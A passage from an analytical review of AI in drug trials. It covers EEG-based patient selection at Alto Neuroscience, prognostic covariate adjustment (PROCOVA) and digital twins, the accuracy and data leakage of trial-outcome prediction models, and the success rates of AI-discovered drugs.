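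The phase IIb trial may have failed because the marker was prognostic, the earlier difference was due to chance, or the drug does not work in depression. The trial may also have missed a modest effect. The announced result cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that a clear difference between subgroups in phase IIa was not enough to make phase IIb succeed.

To test the marker as well as the drug, a sponsor would have to randomise patients with and without the marker and compare the drug's benefit in the two groups. This is expensive because, if half the patients have the marker, detecting a difference in benefit between the groups takes about four times as many participants as detecting an overall benefit of the same size. Enrolling only patients with the marker is cheaper, but a successful trial would not show whether patients without the marker would have benefited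 just as much.

Alto is also testing ALTO-300, which patients take alongside an antidepressant that has not worked well enough. All 239 patients in the phase IIa study added ALTO-300 to their treatment, and 110 had an EEG at the start, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Alto Neuroscience bolstered by positive study results for its precision medicine* (2023). Alto used machine learning to look for EEG patterns that predicted improvement, and required any marker to do so again in an independent group of patients. This guards against chance findings, but without a placebo group it does not rule out a prognostic marker, which would predict improvement whether or not patients took the drug.

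The phase IIb trial of ALTO-300 does have a placebo group and selects patients by the EEG marker. Its primary outcome is again the change in MADRS after six weeks. HMP Global Learning Network reports that before an interim analysis in early 2025, a committee that did not know who was taking the drug excluded some sites and patients, leaving 87 patients with the marker. After the analysis, Alto Neuroscience decided to continue the trial and add about 50 patients, for a final total of about 200. That decision does not show how large the effect was.

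In October 2024, Alto expected the results in the first half of 2025. After the interim analysis, it expected them in mid-2026. In its report on the third quarter of 2026, Alto Neuroscience (2026) moved the date to the first half of 2027 and said it expected results from a trial of ALTO-100 in bipolar depression in mid-2027. The EEG marker therefore has no published placebo-controlled result yet.

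Two of Alto's other drugs have also missed their primary endpoints, but neither trial tested a machine-learned marker for selecting patients. Fierce Biotech's *Alto misses primary efficacy endpoint in phase 2 depression trial* reports that the ALTO-203 trial enrolled 69 people with depression and a reduced ability to feel pleasure. The ALTO-101 trial in schizophrenia used EEG to measure the drug's effect, not to choose patients.

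The ALTO-101 trial is a useful example of how to read a subgroup result. The p-value for the main EEG measure was 0.052 across 83 patients and 0.03 among the 59 with worse cognition. Alto Neuroscience had planned the subgroup analysis in advance, which makes it more credible than one chosen afterwards, but 0.03 is weak evidence when it is one of several results from a trial that missed its endpoint. The company decided not to continue developing the drug independently for this use.

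Alto Neuroscience's top priority is now ALTO-207, for treatment-resistant depression. The company says the drug's phase IIb trial will enrol about 178 adults for whom two to five treatments have failed in their current episode. Treatment history is a much simpler way to select patients than an EEG pattern, and any psychiatrist can check it. One company's record is not enough to show whether AI-based enrichment works in general, and a success with ALTO-300 would considerably strengthen the case for it.

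### What a clinician can add

Clinicians can judge whether a subgroup makes biological sense. The idea that an amyloid drug works better before much damage has occurred predates the AMARANTH re-analysis. Trials of lecanemab and donanemab, two amyloid drugs that slowed decline in early disease, also support it. This makes the AMARANTH finding more credible than a profile that nobody had reason to expect.

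But people can usually find a reason for a result once they have seen it, and here a benefit at either the lower or the higher dose would have had a biological explanation. Vaghari and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a lower dose of this type of drug may be more effective in early disease. Their own analysis found a benefit only at the higher dose, and they conclude that a higher dose may be more effective over two years.

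Biological arguments also supported the markers for ALTO-100 and ALTO-300. The Pharma Letter reported that the ALTO-100 marker fit with how the drug is understood to work, but the drug still failed in patients with the marker. For ALTO-300, Psychiatric Times (2025) lists research in which drugs acting on a serotonin receptor changed the same EEG signal in mice. This links the signal to brain chemistry but does not show that patients with the signal benefit from the drug.

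Clinicians' finding a subgroup plausible is only weak evidence that it is real. Suppose, as a rough example, that an AI system proposes 100 subgroups, of which 10 are real. Clinicians find nine of the 10 real ones plausible, but also 54 of the 90 false ones, because a mechanism is easy to imagine. Of the 63 subgroups they approve, only 14% are real, up from 10%. If researchers instead tested all 100 in new randomised trials with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, about eight real and four or five false subgroups would pass, so nearly two-thirds of those that passed would be real. Clinicians' judgement is more useful for choosing which few subgroups to test this way than for confirming that they are real.

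Clinicians are better placed to judge whether staff can measure a marker reliably. A patient's answer to a question about crying may change from week to week, which could move them in or out of NetraAI's first profile. The measured volume of a brain region may depend on the scanner and the software. Clinicians can ask for repeat measurements to see how many patients would change groups. They can also look for pressure on borderline scores, which PathAI described in liver biopsies used to decide trial entry. If many patients near the cut-off would switch groups on a second test, the trial will enrol people the marker was supposed to exclude, and even a predictive marker will lose much of its value.

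## Adjusting trial results with predicted outcomes: the PROCOVA method

Statisticians can use forecasts of patients' outcomes to make a trial's result more precise, without using them to exclude anyone. PROCOVA (prognostic covariate adjustment), from the San Francisco company Unlearn, does this by adjusting for a forecast of how each participant would fare without the drug. The model behind the forecasts can be too complex for anyone to interpret, and no clinician reviews its predictions. Inaccurate forecasts do not bias the estimate of the drug's effect if the trial follows a few rules, but they can leave the trial with too few participants.

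### How the adjustment works

*Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (Schuler, Walsh and colleagues, 2020) sets out the method for the company Unlearn. A developer trains a model on data from past patients who received a placebo or standard care. The model uses baseline data (measurements taken before treatment) to predict each new participant's outcome without the drug. This prediction is the prognostic score. The trial's statisticians then estimate how closely the scores will match real outcomes, and use that estimate to decide how many people to enrol.

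When the trial ends, the statisticians estimate the drug's effect with a linear regression that includes the score as a covariate, a baseline variable that the analysis takes into account:

outcome = a + b × treatment + c × score + error

Treatment is 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for those on placebo, so b is the drug's estimated effect. The regression estimates a, b and c from the trial's own data. The estimate of b is the difference between the groups' average outcomes, minus c times the difference between their average scores.

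Suppose patients on the drug decline by 4.0 points on average and patients on placebo by 6.0, an apparent benefit of 2.0. By chance, the drug group was already predicted at the start to decline less, by 5.0 points against 5.5. If c is 0.8, this difference accounts for 0.4 points, and the adjusted benefit is 1.6. In another trial, the placebo group might by chance have the smaller predicted decline, and the adjustment would raise the estimate.

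Statisticians have long used analysis of covariance (ANCOVA) to adjust for age, disease severity and simple risk scores. PROCOVA is a version of ANCOVA in which the covariate is a prediction from a model trained on past patients.

### How many participants it saves

The saving depends on R, the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) includes Unlearn's rule of thumb:

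variance with PROCOVA ÷ variance without it ≈ 1 − R²

Variance here measures the uncertainty in the estimated effect. A score whose correlation with the outcome is R accounts for a share R² of the variation in patients' outcomes, and only the remaining variation obscures the drug's effect. The number of participants needed therefore falls by the same share, R². The rule works best when the two groups are the same size and the score predicts equally well in both. The table applies the rule to a trial that would need 400 participants without adjustment.

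| Correlation | Variance remaining | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 364 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 336 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 300 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 144 |

Overestimating the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes when planning a trial can leave it underpowered. Suppose a sponsor expects a correlation of 0.5 and enrols 300 people. If the true correlation is 0.3, the trial needs 364 people to reach its intended 80% power, and with 300 it has only about 72%. If the sponsor had enrolled 400 people instead of reducing the sample size in anticipation of the adjustment, the power would have been about 84%.

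Unlearn's procedure guards against this by multiplying the expected correlation by a deflation factor. A factor of 0.9 would lower the correlation from 0.5 to 0.45 and raise enrolment to 319, still short of 364. A factor of 0.5 would raise enrolment to 375. Unlearn suggests a factor close to 1 if developers have tested the model extensively on outside data, and about 0.5 if they built and tested it on the same data. EMA also wants sponsors to calculate what would happen under less favourable assumptions.

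Unlearn's own re-analysis of a trial of DHA, an omega-3 fatty acid, in 402 people with Alzheimer's disease shows a shortfall of this kind. The company developed two models using historical data from 6,919 people, keeping some of the records for testing. It measured the correlation in 345 people from the test records who resembled the trial's participants. The last row of the table is derived from the confidence intervals in the re-analysis.

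| | Random forest | Deep learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation in the test group | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Expected reduction in variance | 13% | 18% |
| Reduction in the DHA trial | 7% | 14% |

With a deflation factor of 0.9, the expected reductions would have been about 10% and 15%, which is close for the deep learning model but still too high for the random forest. The overestimate made little practical difference. When Unlearn repeated the analysis with the smaller samples its method prescribed, 361 and 343 people, the confidence intervals were ±2.05 and ±2.04 points, against ±2.03 for the unadjusted analysis of all 402. The error could be larger for a model trained on less similar patients. The re-analysis also left out people who had dropped out, which EMA said would not be acceptable in a regulatory submission.

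### Why poor predictions do not bias the result

Suppose someone replaced the prognostic score with the last digit of each participant's telephone number. Because staff assign treatment at random, the average digit would be about the same in both groups. The digit would also be unrelated to the outcome, so the regression would set c close to zero, and the adjustment would hardly change the estimated effect or its precision.

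A prediction error that is the same for every patient, such as two points too much decline, also leaves the estimated treatment effect unchanged, because it disappears when the regression compares the two groups. *On the uncertainty from the first-stage estimation of prognostic covariate adjustment* (2026) states more generally that the estimate approaches the true average effect as a trial grows, even if both the prediction model and the regression are wrong.

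The guarantee holds for large samples because the regression estimates c from the same patients. In a small trial, the usual formulas can make the result look more certain than it is, so EMA recommended more cautious ones. Trials with unequal groups need similar care, since a model trained on untreated patients may predict less well for those on the drug.

The guarantee also requires the score to use only baseline data. If the score included a memory test taken three months into treatment, and the drug had already improved memory by then, the adjustment would remove part of the drug's benefit from the estimated effect. The FDA likewise defines covariate adjustment as using information measured before randomisation.

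The sponsor must also finalise the model and the analysis, including how to handle missing data, before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a statistician could try ten scores and report the one most favourable to the drug. The model's training data must be independent of the trial, so they cannot include its participants.

A reviewer can check all of this without knowing how the model works. The reviewer needs a dated list of inputs, a locked copy of the model and an analysis plan written in advance. Unlike a pathologist reviewing a biopsy score from AIM-NASH, the reviewer doesn't have to judge whether a particular patient's prediction is sensible. A clinician who corrected individual predictions after seeing the outcomes could introduce the bias that the rules prevent.

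This makes PROCOVA the strongest case in drug trials for relying on an opaque model. London's argument for accepting unexplained tools requires evidence that they work. With PROCOVA, the estimate stays sound even if the model predicts badly, so validation is needed only to judge how much precision the trial will gain. An explanation could still help with planning by showing, for example, that the score relies heavily on a brain scan that many participants in the new trial will not have. The sponsor should then expect a lower correlation.

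### How much the score adds to ordinary adjustment

Much of the gain is available without AI. If an outcome changes in a straight line with each baseline measurement, ordinary adjustment already captures the relationship and a predicted outcome adds nothing. The prediction helps when the pattern is more complicated, for example when age matters only in people with a certain gene.

Schuler and colleagues showed this in simulated trials of 500 patients, using a random forest trained on 10,000 past patients. The table gives the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the estimated and true effects.

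| Simulated situation | No adjustment | Ordinary covariates | Ordinary covariates and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved relationship | 0.076 | 0.051 | 0.017 |
| Straight-line relationship | 0.035 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Drug's effect varies between patients | 0.055 | 0.030 | 0.021 |
| Past data measured a different outcome | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| Past patients differed from the trial's | 0.077 | 0.050 | 0.049 |

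The score reduced the error by two-thirds in the first row but hardly at all in the last, where the model was trained on patients unlike those in the trial.

Results from real data are closer to the less favourable rows. In Schuler and colleagues' version of the DHA re-analysis, the confidence interval for the effect on a cognitive test was ±2.02 points without adjustment. Adjusting for 37 ordinary measurements narrowed it to ±1.72, and adding the score narrowed it only slightly further, to ±1.69. This comparison may understate the score's benefit, because trials rarely adjust for so many measurements. Fitting that many to 402 patients can also make the interval narrower than it should be.

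Adjusting for one well-chosen measurement works nearly as well, though. In the historical data, the best single predictor, part of a cognitive test, had a correlation of 0.39 with the outcome, compared with 0.44 for the score. A trial that needed 400 people without adjustment would need about 339 with that measurement and 323 with the score.

A bad score can also reduce precision. Schuler and colleagues prove that this never happens in large samples, provided the regression lets the score's influence differ between the groups. But *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (2024) reports a simulation in which the historical data followed a different pattern from the trial, and the PROCOVA estimate had a larger error than one based on the trial data alone. The paper attributes this to the score introducing more noise than it explained.

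One reason is that the weights in the score are fixed in advance, whereas ordinary adjustment uses data from the trial's own patients to fit a separate weight for each measurement. *The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023) therefore considers it safer to include a few ordinary covariates, such as the baseline value of the outcome, alongside the score. EMA allows this but warns that overlap between the score and these covariates could reduce precision, and it wants more research on the effect.

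The method is also harder to apply to trials that measure survival, which include many cancer trials. *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2026) explains that simply adding the score to a Cox model, the standard way to estimate a hazard ratio, loses the guarantee. Adjustment changes what the trial estimates, because the hazard ratio among patients with the same outlook generally differs from the ratio for the whole group, even in a perfectly balanced trial. The paper proposes a way to use the score while still estimating the ratio for the whole group.

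### Predicted patients in place of a control group

Unlearn calls its forecasts "digital twins" both in PROCOVA and when they replace a control group altogether, but the risks are very different. PROCOVA compares patients on the drug with real patients on placebo, and uses the forecasts only to refine that comparison. In a single-arm study, everyone takes the drug, so their results are compared with the forecasts instead.

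Suppose a model predicts that patients will lose 10 points in a year, but care has improved and they would now lose only 8. They take a drug that does nothing and lose 8 points. A comparison with their digital twins would suggest that the drug reduced their loss by 2 points. Enrolling more patients makes this worse, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong estimate.

Predictions can correlate highly with actual outcomes and still be wrong on average. If every prediction is 2 points too high, the correlation is the same as if they were all correct. A model that works well for PROCOVA may therefore be unfit to replace a control group, because that use requires the average prediction to be right for the trial's patients and hospitals under current care.

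Developers can test this by predicting the results of recent placebo groups that they did not use for training. This test cannot rule out unrecorded differences between the people who join a new study and those in the old data, a problem that also undermined some of the Trial Pathfinder replications. Patients in a single-arm study also know they are taking the drug, which can affect how they and their doctors rate symptoms. Experts would have to look for each of these errors, whereas randomisation deals with differences between the groups without anyone having to identify them. An explanation of the model would be more useful here than in PROCOVA, because it might reveal that the model relies on something that has changed, but it could not show that the average prediction was right.

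Sponsors turn to such comparisons when a placebo group is hard to justify, as in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease with a median survival of two to three years after diagnosis. In February, Unlearn (2026) announced that VectorY Therapeutics would use digital twins as the comparison in PIONEER-ALS, an early study without a placebo group. The analysis is exploratory, a use that fits the evidence better than supporting approval would. According to Unlearn (2026), SOLA Biosciences plans a similar comparison, alongside standard analyses, in a study of an ALS gene therapy. In November, Unlearn (2026) announced that it is also estimating how participants in a completed obesity study would have done without the drug.

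Alzheimer's researchers are interested for a similar reason, since approved drugs now make it harder to justify giving people a placebo. *Digital twins techniques in the design of Alzheimer’s disease clinical trials* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the feasibility of digital twins "largely untested". *A digital twin technique using external observational data to reduce sample sizes* (Andrews and Collins, 2025) describes a different design, which takes a twin for each participant from an outside observational study. This design had more power than a conventional trial in simulations, but its value in practice would depend on how closely the outside patients resembled the participants.

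Unlearn does not claim that predicted patients can fully replace real ones yet. In the sponsored Fierce Biotech article *How Unlearn is building a scientific intelligence layer for clinical development*, Unlearn's head of AI, Aaron Smith, calls a fully synthetic control group a long-term possibility. He says Unlearn has mainly used synthetic comparisons to inform companies' internal decisions.

### What regulators accepted and how far sponsors have used it

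In September 2022, EMA qualified PROCOVA for the main analysis of phase II and III trials with continuous outcomes, such as a score on a cognitive test. It did not rank the method above other kinds of adjustment, and it declined to qualify any procedure for building the prediction model. A sponsor may use the predicted outcomes to justify enrolling fewer people only if its sample size calculation allows for uncertainty in the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. The trial must also remain large enough for its other purposes, such as detecting side effects.

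The FDA did not qualify PROCOVA separately. In May 2023 it issued general guidance, *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023), and it then turned down Unlearn's application to a pilot programme for new methods because that guidance already covered PROCOVA. *US FDA comments on Unlearn's PROCOVA methodology* (Fisher, 2024) reproduces the agency's comments for the company. The FDA agreed that the method is a form of ANCOVA and is valid if the score comes from independent data and the sponsor specifies it in advance. It added that PROCOVA "may or may not" be more precise than traditional adjustment, and that it is usually good practice to plan a trial's size without counting on the adjustment. Unlearn calls the method "FDA-supported" in its press releases, which is stronger than what the agency wrote.

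A sponsor that follows the FDA's advice gets more power from PROCOVA but does not enrol fewer participants. The published reductions in sample size are estimates of what sponsors could have achieved, based on re-analyses of completed Alzheimer's trials and one simulation. *Assessment of AI‐generated digital twin (DT) methodology on reduction of treatment effect* (Wang, Florian et al., 2025) re-analysed AbbVie's AWARE trial of tilavonemab, which had 453 patients. *Accelerating randomized clinical trials in Alzheimer’s Disease* (Yakubu, Bogert et al., 2025) re-analysed three phase III trials. *Leveraging digital twins for sample size reduction, powering secondary endpoints or subgroups* (Kusiak, Mak‐McCully et al., 2025) simulated a trial of donanemab. Unlearn employees took part in all three studies.

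| Trial | Reduction in variance | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| DHA | 7–14% | 10–15% of all participants |
| AWARE | about 11% | 5–10% of all participants |
| Three phase III trials | 5–10% beyond standard adjustment | 7–17% of the placebo group |
| Simulated donanemab trial | – | up to 24% of the control group |

A reduction in the placebo group is a smaller percentage of the whole trial. In a trial with 200 people in each group, a 10% reduction in variance would let the sponsor cut the placebo group to 164, which is 18% fewer people in that group but only 9% fewer in the trial. The 24% placebo group reduction in the last row is likewise about 12% of all participants.

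The three phase III trials are the most informative because they show what the score added to the adjustment a sponsor would have made anyway. A gain of 5–10% is worthwhile in a trial with thousands of participants, but it is well below the 25% to 64% in Unlearn's examples, which assume correlations of 0.5 and 0.8. The correlations in AWARE were 0.31 and 0.36.

No published report seems to describe a trial that enrolled fewer people because of PROCOVA and then achieved its planned precision. EU regulators had seen only a few submissions that combined several measurements into one prognostic covariate, according to notes from a May meeting, published by EFSPI (2026), a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry. In the Fierce Biotech article, Smith said phase III trials using the company's analysis were imminent.

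In July, Unlearn (2026) announced that it would apply digital twins to two trials of Acumen Pharmaceuticals' Alzheimer's drug sabirnetug. One, ALTITUDE-AD, is a randomised phase II trial with first results expected in late 2026. It had already enrolled all 542 participants, so the twins' forecasts could make the estimate of the drug's effect more precise but could no longer make the trial smaller.

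## Predicting which trials will fail, and the record on failure rates

A poor forecast of a patient's outcome in PROCOVA reduces a trial's precision somewhat, but a poor forecast of the whole trial can do more harm, because a sponsor that believes it may abandon a drug that works. Developers often report high accuracy for models that predict trial outcomes, but they ran most of their tests on trials that had already ended. On recent trials chosen because nobody had published their results before a cutoff date, the best systems had a balanced accuracy of about 74% on the most common type of question. The studies behind these tools also don't show that sponsors who use them run fewer failed trials.

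### How models forecast an outcome

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *HINT*, described the task with a formula:

ŷ = f(M, D, C)

M stands for the drug's molecules, D for the diseases and C for the eligibility criteria. The output ŷ is the predicted probability of success, and f is a neural network trained on past trials. HINT converts each input into a list of numbers. For the disease, it uses the position in a standard medical classification, so its predictions for a rare cancer can draw on data from related cancers. Fu and colleagues first trained parts of the network on data about how the body handles known drugs and on the record of earlier trials in each disease. Another part fills in missing data about a molecule.

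HINT has no information about the sponsor or the participating hospitals, but some other models do, such as the approval model that relied on the sponsor's history. Insilico Medicine's inClinico combines three scores, which cover the trial's design, its eligibility criteria, and the drug's target (the molecule in the body that the drug acts on), according to *AI-Powered inClinico Aims To Solve The Phase 2-To-3 Transition Problem* (Borfitz, 2023). The company trained the system on more than 55,000 phase II trials.

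The definition of success also varies between models. Teodoro and colleagues found 23 studies that predict success in a phase and 16 that predict approval. They write that, in practice, the phase models predict whether a trial will finish or stop early. By that measure, a completed trial that finds no benefit would count as a success.

Some developers use labels that are themselves machine predictions, as *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) did for neuroscience trials. Its labels gave an average phase II success rate of 56.7%, about twice the 28.0% that Citeline found across all diseases. The two figures need not match, because Citeline counted drugs that moved to the next phase, and a sponsor may not continue even when a trial goes well. A manager who reads "57% likely to succeed" needs to know whether the model predicts a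 good trial result or a move to the next phase.

HINT's scores are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Fu and colleagues reported a PR-AUC of 0.772 in phase I, 0.607 in phase II and 0.623 in phase III. PR-AUC reflects both the share of successful trials a model finds and the share of its predicted successes that are real. Random guessing scores about the same as the share of successful trials in the test set, so 0.772 is well above chance if 40% of the phase I trials succeeded, but barely above it if 75% did.

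Later tests were less favourable. In *Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?* (2024), HINT had a balanced accuracy of 47.0% in phase I, slightly worse than guessing, and 59.3% in phase III. GPT-4o scored 53.3% in phase II because it predicted success for nearly every trial, including 93% of those that failed. *ClinicalReTrial* (2026) reports a harder test in which models had to predict whether a trial would succeed, or would fail because of enrolment, safety or efficacy. HINT scored 0.47 to 0.55, depending on the phase, where 0.5 is chance. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, did better in every phase.

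### Leakage and predictions made in advance

Leakage occurs when a model is tested with information that nobody would have had when the forecast was needed. Trial registries are one source, because sponsors update their entries. Suppose a trial planned to enrol 300 people and closed after enrolling 41. A model given the final entry can learn that such low enrolment goes with failure, but a sponsor deciding whether to start the trial would have had only the planned figure of 300.

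Leakage can also occur when developers assign trials to training and testing at random. The model may learn from a 2019 trial that a type of drug does not work and then "predict" the failure of a similar trial from 2015. Insilico Medicine avoided this by training inClinico on trials from 1995 to 2017 and testing it on results from 2018 to 2021. According to Borfitz, the AUC was 0.88, meaning the system scored a successful trial higher than a failed one 88% of the time. For drugs that were the first to use their mechanism, the AUC fell to 0.72.

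A test that splits trials by date is still retrospective. The developers can know the results while they build the system, and may try several versions and report the best. Publishing the predictions before the results prevents this, and Insilico Medicine has done so since 2016. One set of its forecasts covered more than 40 phase II trials run by small and medium-sized companies. By August 2023, 14 had reported results, and inClinico had been right about 11 (79%).

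This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The uncertainty range for 11 correct predictions out of 14 is about 49% to 95%. If these trials succeeded at Citeline's average rate for phase II, predicting failure every time would have been right about ten times. Insilico Medicine also judged the outcomes by the companies' share prices, which can fall after a good result if investors expected a better one. Knapen and colleagues list the AUC of 0.88 alongside the accuracy of 79%, but the AUC comes from the retrospective test and only the accuracy comes from published forecasts.

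### Testing language models on unpublished results

Leakage is harder to prevent with language models, because their training text may include press releases, conference abstracts and news about the trials in the test. *DeepImagine* (2026) argues that older benchmarks probably contain many such trials. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to avoid this problem in *CT Open*. They used software to search the web and medical databases for results published before a cutoff date, and discarded any trial for which it found one.

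They then checked 50 of the remaining trials by hand, spending two to four hours on some of them, and found no results for 49. For the other, the lead investigator had posted on LinkedIn a blurry photograph of a conference poster that seemed to show partial results, so the researchers removed that trial too.

The benchmark's questions are about individual outcome measures. Most concern whether patients on the treatment did significantly better than the comparison group ("superiority"). Others concern whether the trial, or at least one of its treatment groups, met an endpoint. The next table shows balanced accuracy on both kinds of question, for trials with no published results before the end of January 2025 (Winter) or the end of August 2025 (Summer). Guessing would score 50%.

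| System | Superiority, Winter | Superiority, Summer | Endpoint, Winter | Endpoint, Summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 58.6% | 73.1% | 70.6% | 67.2% |
| Small neural network | 57.9% | 67.6% | 72.3% | 67.8% |
| o3-mini | 68.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 73.7% | 77.6% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.9% | 73.7% | 80.2% | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, shown similar past trials | 69.6% | 74.1% | 81.9% | 62.7% |

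On the Summer questions, logistic regression scored within about a point of the best system on superiority, and the small neural network beat every language model on endpoints. All the language models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Opus 4.5's training data ran to the end of August 2025, so it could have included the results of some Winter trials but should not have included those of the Summer trials. On endpoint questions, Opus scored highest of the three language models in the Winter set and lowest in the Summer set. Wang and colleagues present this as a possible effect of leakage. The evidence is suggestive at best, because GPT-5's score also fell, by 19 points compared with 22 for Opus. The Summer endpoint questions may have been harder for language models.

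Showing the models about 15 similar completed trials helped only a little. In one case, a model found a relevant earlier trial but overlooked that the new trial was enrolling exactly the patients the earlier one had excluded. A clinician who compared the two protocols could catch this kind of mistake.

The scores do not translate directly into a sponsor's decision. About two-thirds of the Summer questions concern secondary endpoints, while the decision to continue developing a drug usually depends on the primary endpoint. The benchmark also requires published results, so it leaves out trials that end without reporting any.

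These tests were also retrospective, since the researchers ran the models after the results had come out. The first live round required predictions by 31 May 2026, with scores due in early September. A live round is a much better test than any developer's own because all entrants must submit their predictions before the results appear.

### What a forecast would do to a drug portfolio

In a hypothetical example, a sponsor has 100 phase II programmes, of which 30 would succeed. Its model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, so its balanced accuracy is 70%, close to the better results in the table above.

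| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommends continuing | 24 | 28 | 52 |
| Model recommends stopping | 6 | 42 | 48 |

If the sponsor follows the model, its success rate rises from 30% to 46% (24 of 52), even though it produces fewer new medicines. It avoids 42 failed trials but also drops six drugs that work, so it ends up with 24 successes instead of 30.

The model's value depends on how the sponsor would use the money saved. If the sponsor has no other drugs to test, it saves the cost of 48 trials but loses six successes, which is worthwhile only if a phase II success is worth less than the cost of eight trials. The model helps much more if the sponsor has 200 such candidates but can afford only 104 trials. Testing the 104 that the model recommends would give 48 successes, compared with about 31 if the sponsor chose at random.

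Companies can also raise their success rate by avoiding drugs with new mechanisms. inClinico was less accurate for these drugs, and a model that relies on past successes may score them low because nothing like them has succeeded before. If sponsors followed these scores, fewer trials might fail, but patients with poorly treated diseases might get fewer new options.

### Explanations that name what a team cannot change

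inClinico explains its scores with a SHAP plot, a chart based on Shapley values that shows how much each input raised or lowered a forecast. For a phase II trial run by Corcept Therapeutics, the design score was 29%, and one factor that lowered it was the planned enrolment of 70 people. Users can change an input and see how the score responds.

A development team can change the size of a trial, but many other inputs to a prediction are fixed by the time it writes a protocol. One is the drug's target, which a phase II team can't change without starting again with another drug. In inClinico's retrospective test, the target score alone had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.88 for all three scores together.

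Wang and colleagues measured which inputs mattered most to two of their simpler models. They shuffled one input at a time between trials and recorded how far the model's score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell. The table gives some of the results. A dash means the input was not among that model's top ten.

| Input | Logistic regression | Random forest | What the team could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | 0.042 | 0.025 | Choose another, if regulators accept it |
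| Comparison group | 0.038 | 0.010 | Sometimes choose another |
| Countries | 0.017 | – | Choose other sites |
| Type of sponsor | 0.012 | 0.003 | Nothing |
| Disease | 0.006 | 0.022 | Nothing |
| Eligibility criteria | 0.004 | 0.013 | Loosen or tighten them |
| Number of participants | – | 0.001 | Enrol more |

An explanation that cites the disease does little to help improve a trial's design. It can still help a manager decide whether to fund the trial, by showing that the forecast contains little beyond the historical average. Suppose that 20% of cancer trials and 60% of infection trials succeed, and that a model's forecasts are based only on the disease. In a test with equal numbers of each type of trial, its AUC would be about 0.71. But it would give every cancer drug the same score, so it could not help a cancer company choose between two of its own drugs.

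Changing an input that the team controls can also raise the forecast without improving the drug's prospects. Insilico Medicine (2024) advertises the "exact quantified influence" of protocol details, but this is their influence on the prediction rather than on the trial's result. Large trials may have succeeded more often partly because companies spend more on drugs they already believe in. Enrolling 200 people instead of 70 would increase statistical power, but the forecast could rise by more or less than that increase justifies. Comparing a drug with placebo instead of the best existing treatment makes a significant result more likely, but tells doctors less about whether to prescribe it.

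The risk grows when software also redesigns the trial. *ClinicalReTrial* describes AI agents that revise protocols in a simulation built on a prediction model. Such a system can find changes that improve the model's prediction but would not help in a real trial. An expert can catch some of them by asking why a change should work. For example, Insilico Medicine's president, Alex Aliper, said in a webinar that the placebo effect in neuroscience trials seems stronger in the United States than elsewhere. If inClinico favours sites in other countries, a team can compare placebo groups from earlier trials to see whether this difference justifies the choice.

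Experts are also necessary because language models still make mistakes in trial design. *TrialDesignBench* (2026) tested them on designing phase I trials, and none matched the reference designs. *TrialDesignBench* warns that the models can be confidently wrong and recommends keeping an expert in the loop. The reference designs follow one expert procedure, so a design that differs from them is not always bad.

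The forecast itself is much harder for an expert to correct. *Uncertainty Quantification and Interpretability for Clinical Trial Approval Prediction* added a rule to HINT that withholds uncertain predictions, and the scores for the remaining trials improved in every phase. Experts in DELIVER could settle uncertain cases by reading the patients' records, but a team with an uncertain trial forecast has no such record and must rely on its own judgement.

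### Success rates of AI-discovered drugs

A phase I success rate of almost 90% is the figure most often cited as evidence that AI reduces failure. It comes from Jayatunga and colleagues' 2024 analysis of drugs from more than 100 companies built around AI. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, they found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015, but only a minority had results. The confidence intervals in the table are calculated from the counts.

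| | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Citeline, all drugs, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 | 87.5% | 68–97% | 47.3% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% | 28.0% |

The phase I rate is high even at the bottom of its interval. The phase II result is compatible with a rate anywhere from far below the industry average to more than twice that average. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes 40% as typical of past phase II trials.

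One explanation for the difference is that phase I mainly tests the molecule, while phase II mainly tests whether acting on its target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates and absorbs well, but does not yet make that benefit to patients more likely. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises an alternative explanation from Bender and colleagues, who argue that most of the AI programmes use well-understood biology and chemistry, which are less likely to cause safety problems whoever designs the drug. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing AI-designed drugs with conventional drugs for the same targets.

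The definition of an AI-discovered drug was also broad, covering newly designed molecules, vaccines, existing drugs that AI had matched to a new disease, and compounds aimed at a target AI had identified. The 24 were the first to finish phase I, so they may not be typical of the rest.

Reviews from autumn 2026 still rely on this count, which includes data only up to 2023. More recent evidence comes mainly from individual drugs. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that rentosertib, an AI-designed drug for a lung-scarring disease, was well tolerated and showed a benefit that increased with the dose in a phase IIa trial of 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists several setbacks, including the limited efficacy of Recursion's REC-994 and a cancer programme that Exscientia stopped after disappointing data from a competitor. Adding these cases to the four out of ten would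 be misleading without a new search for every AI-discovered drug that has since completed phase II.

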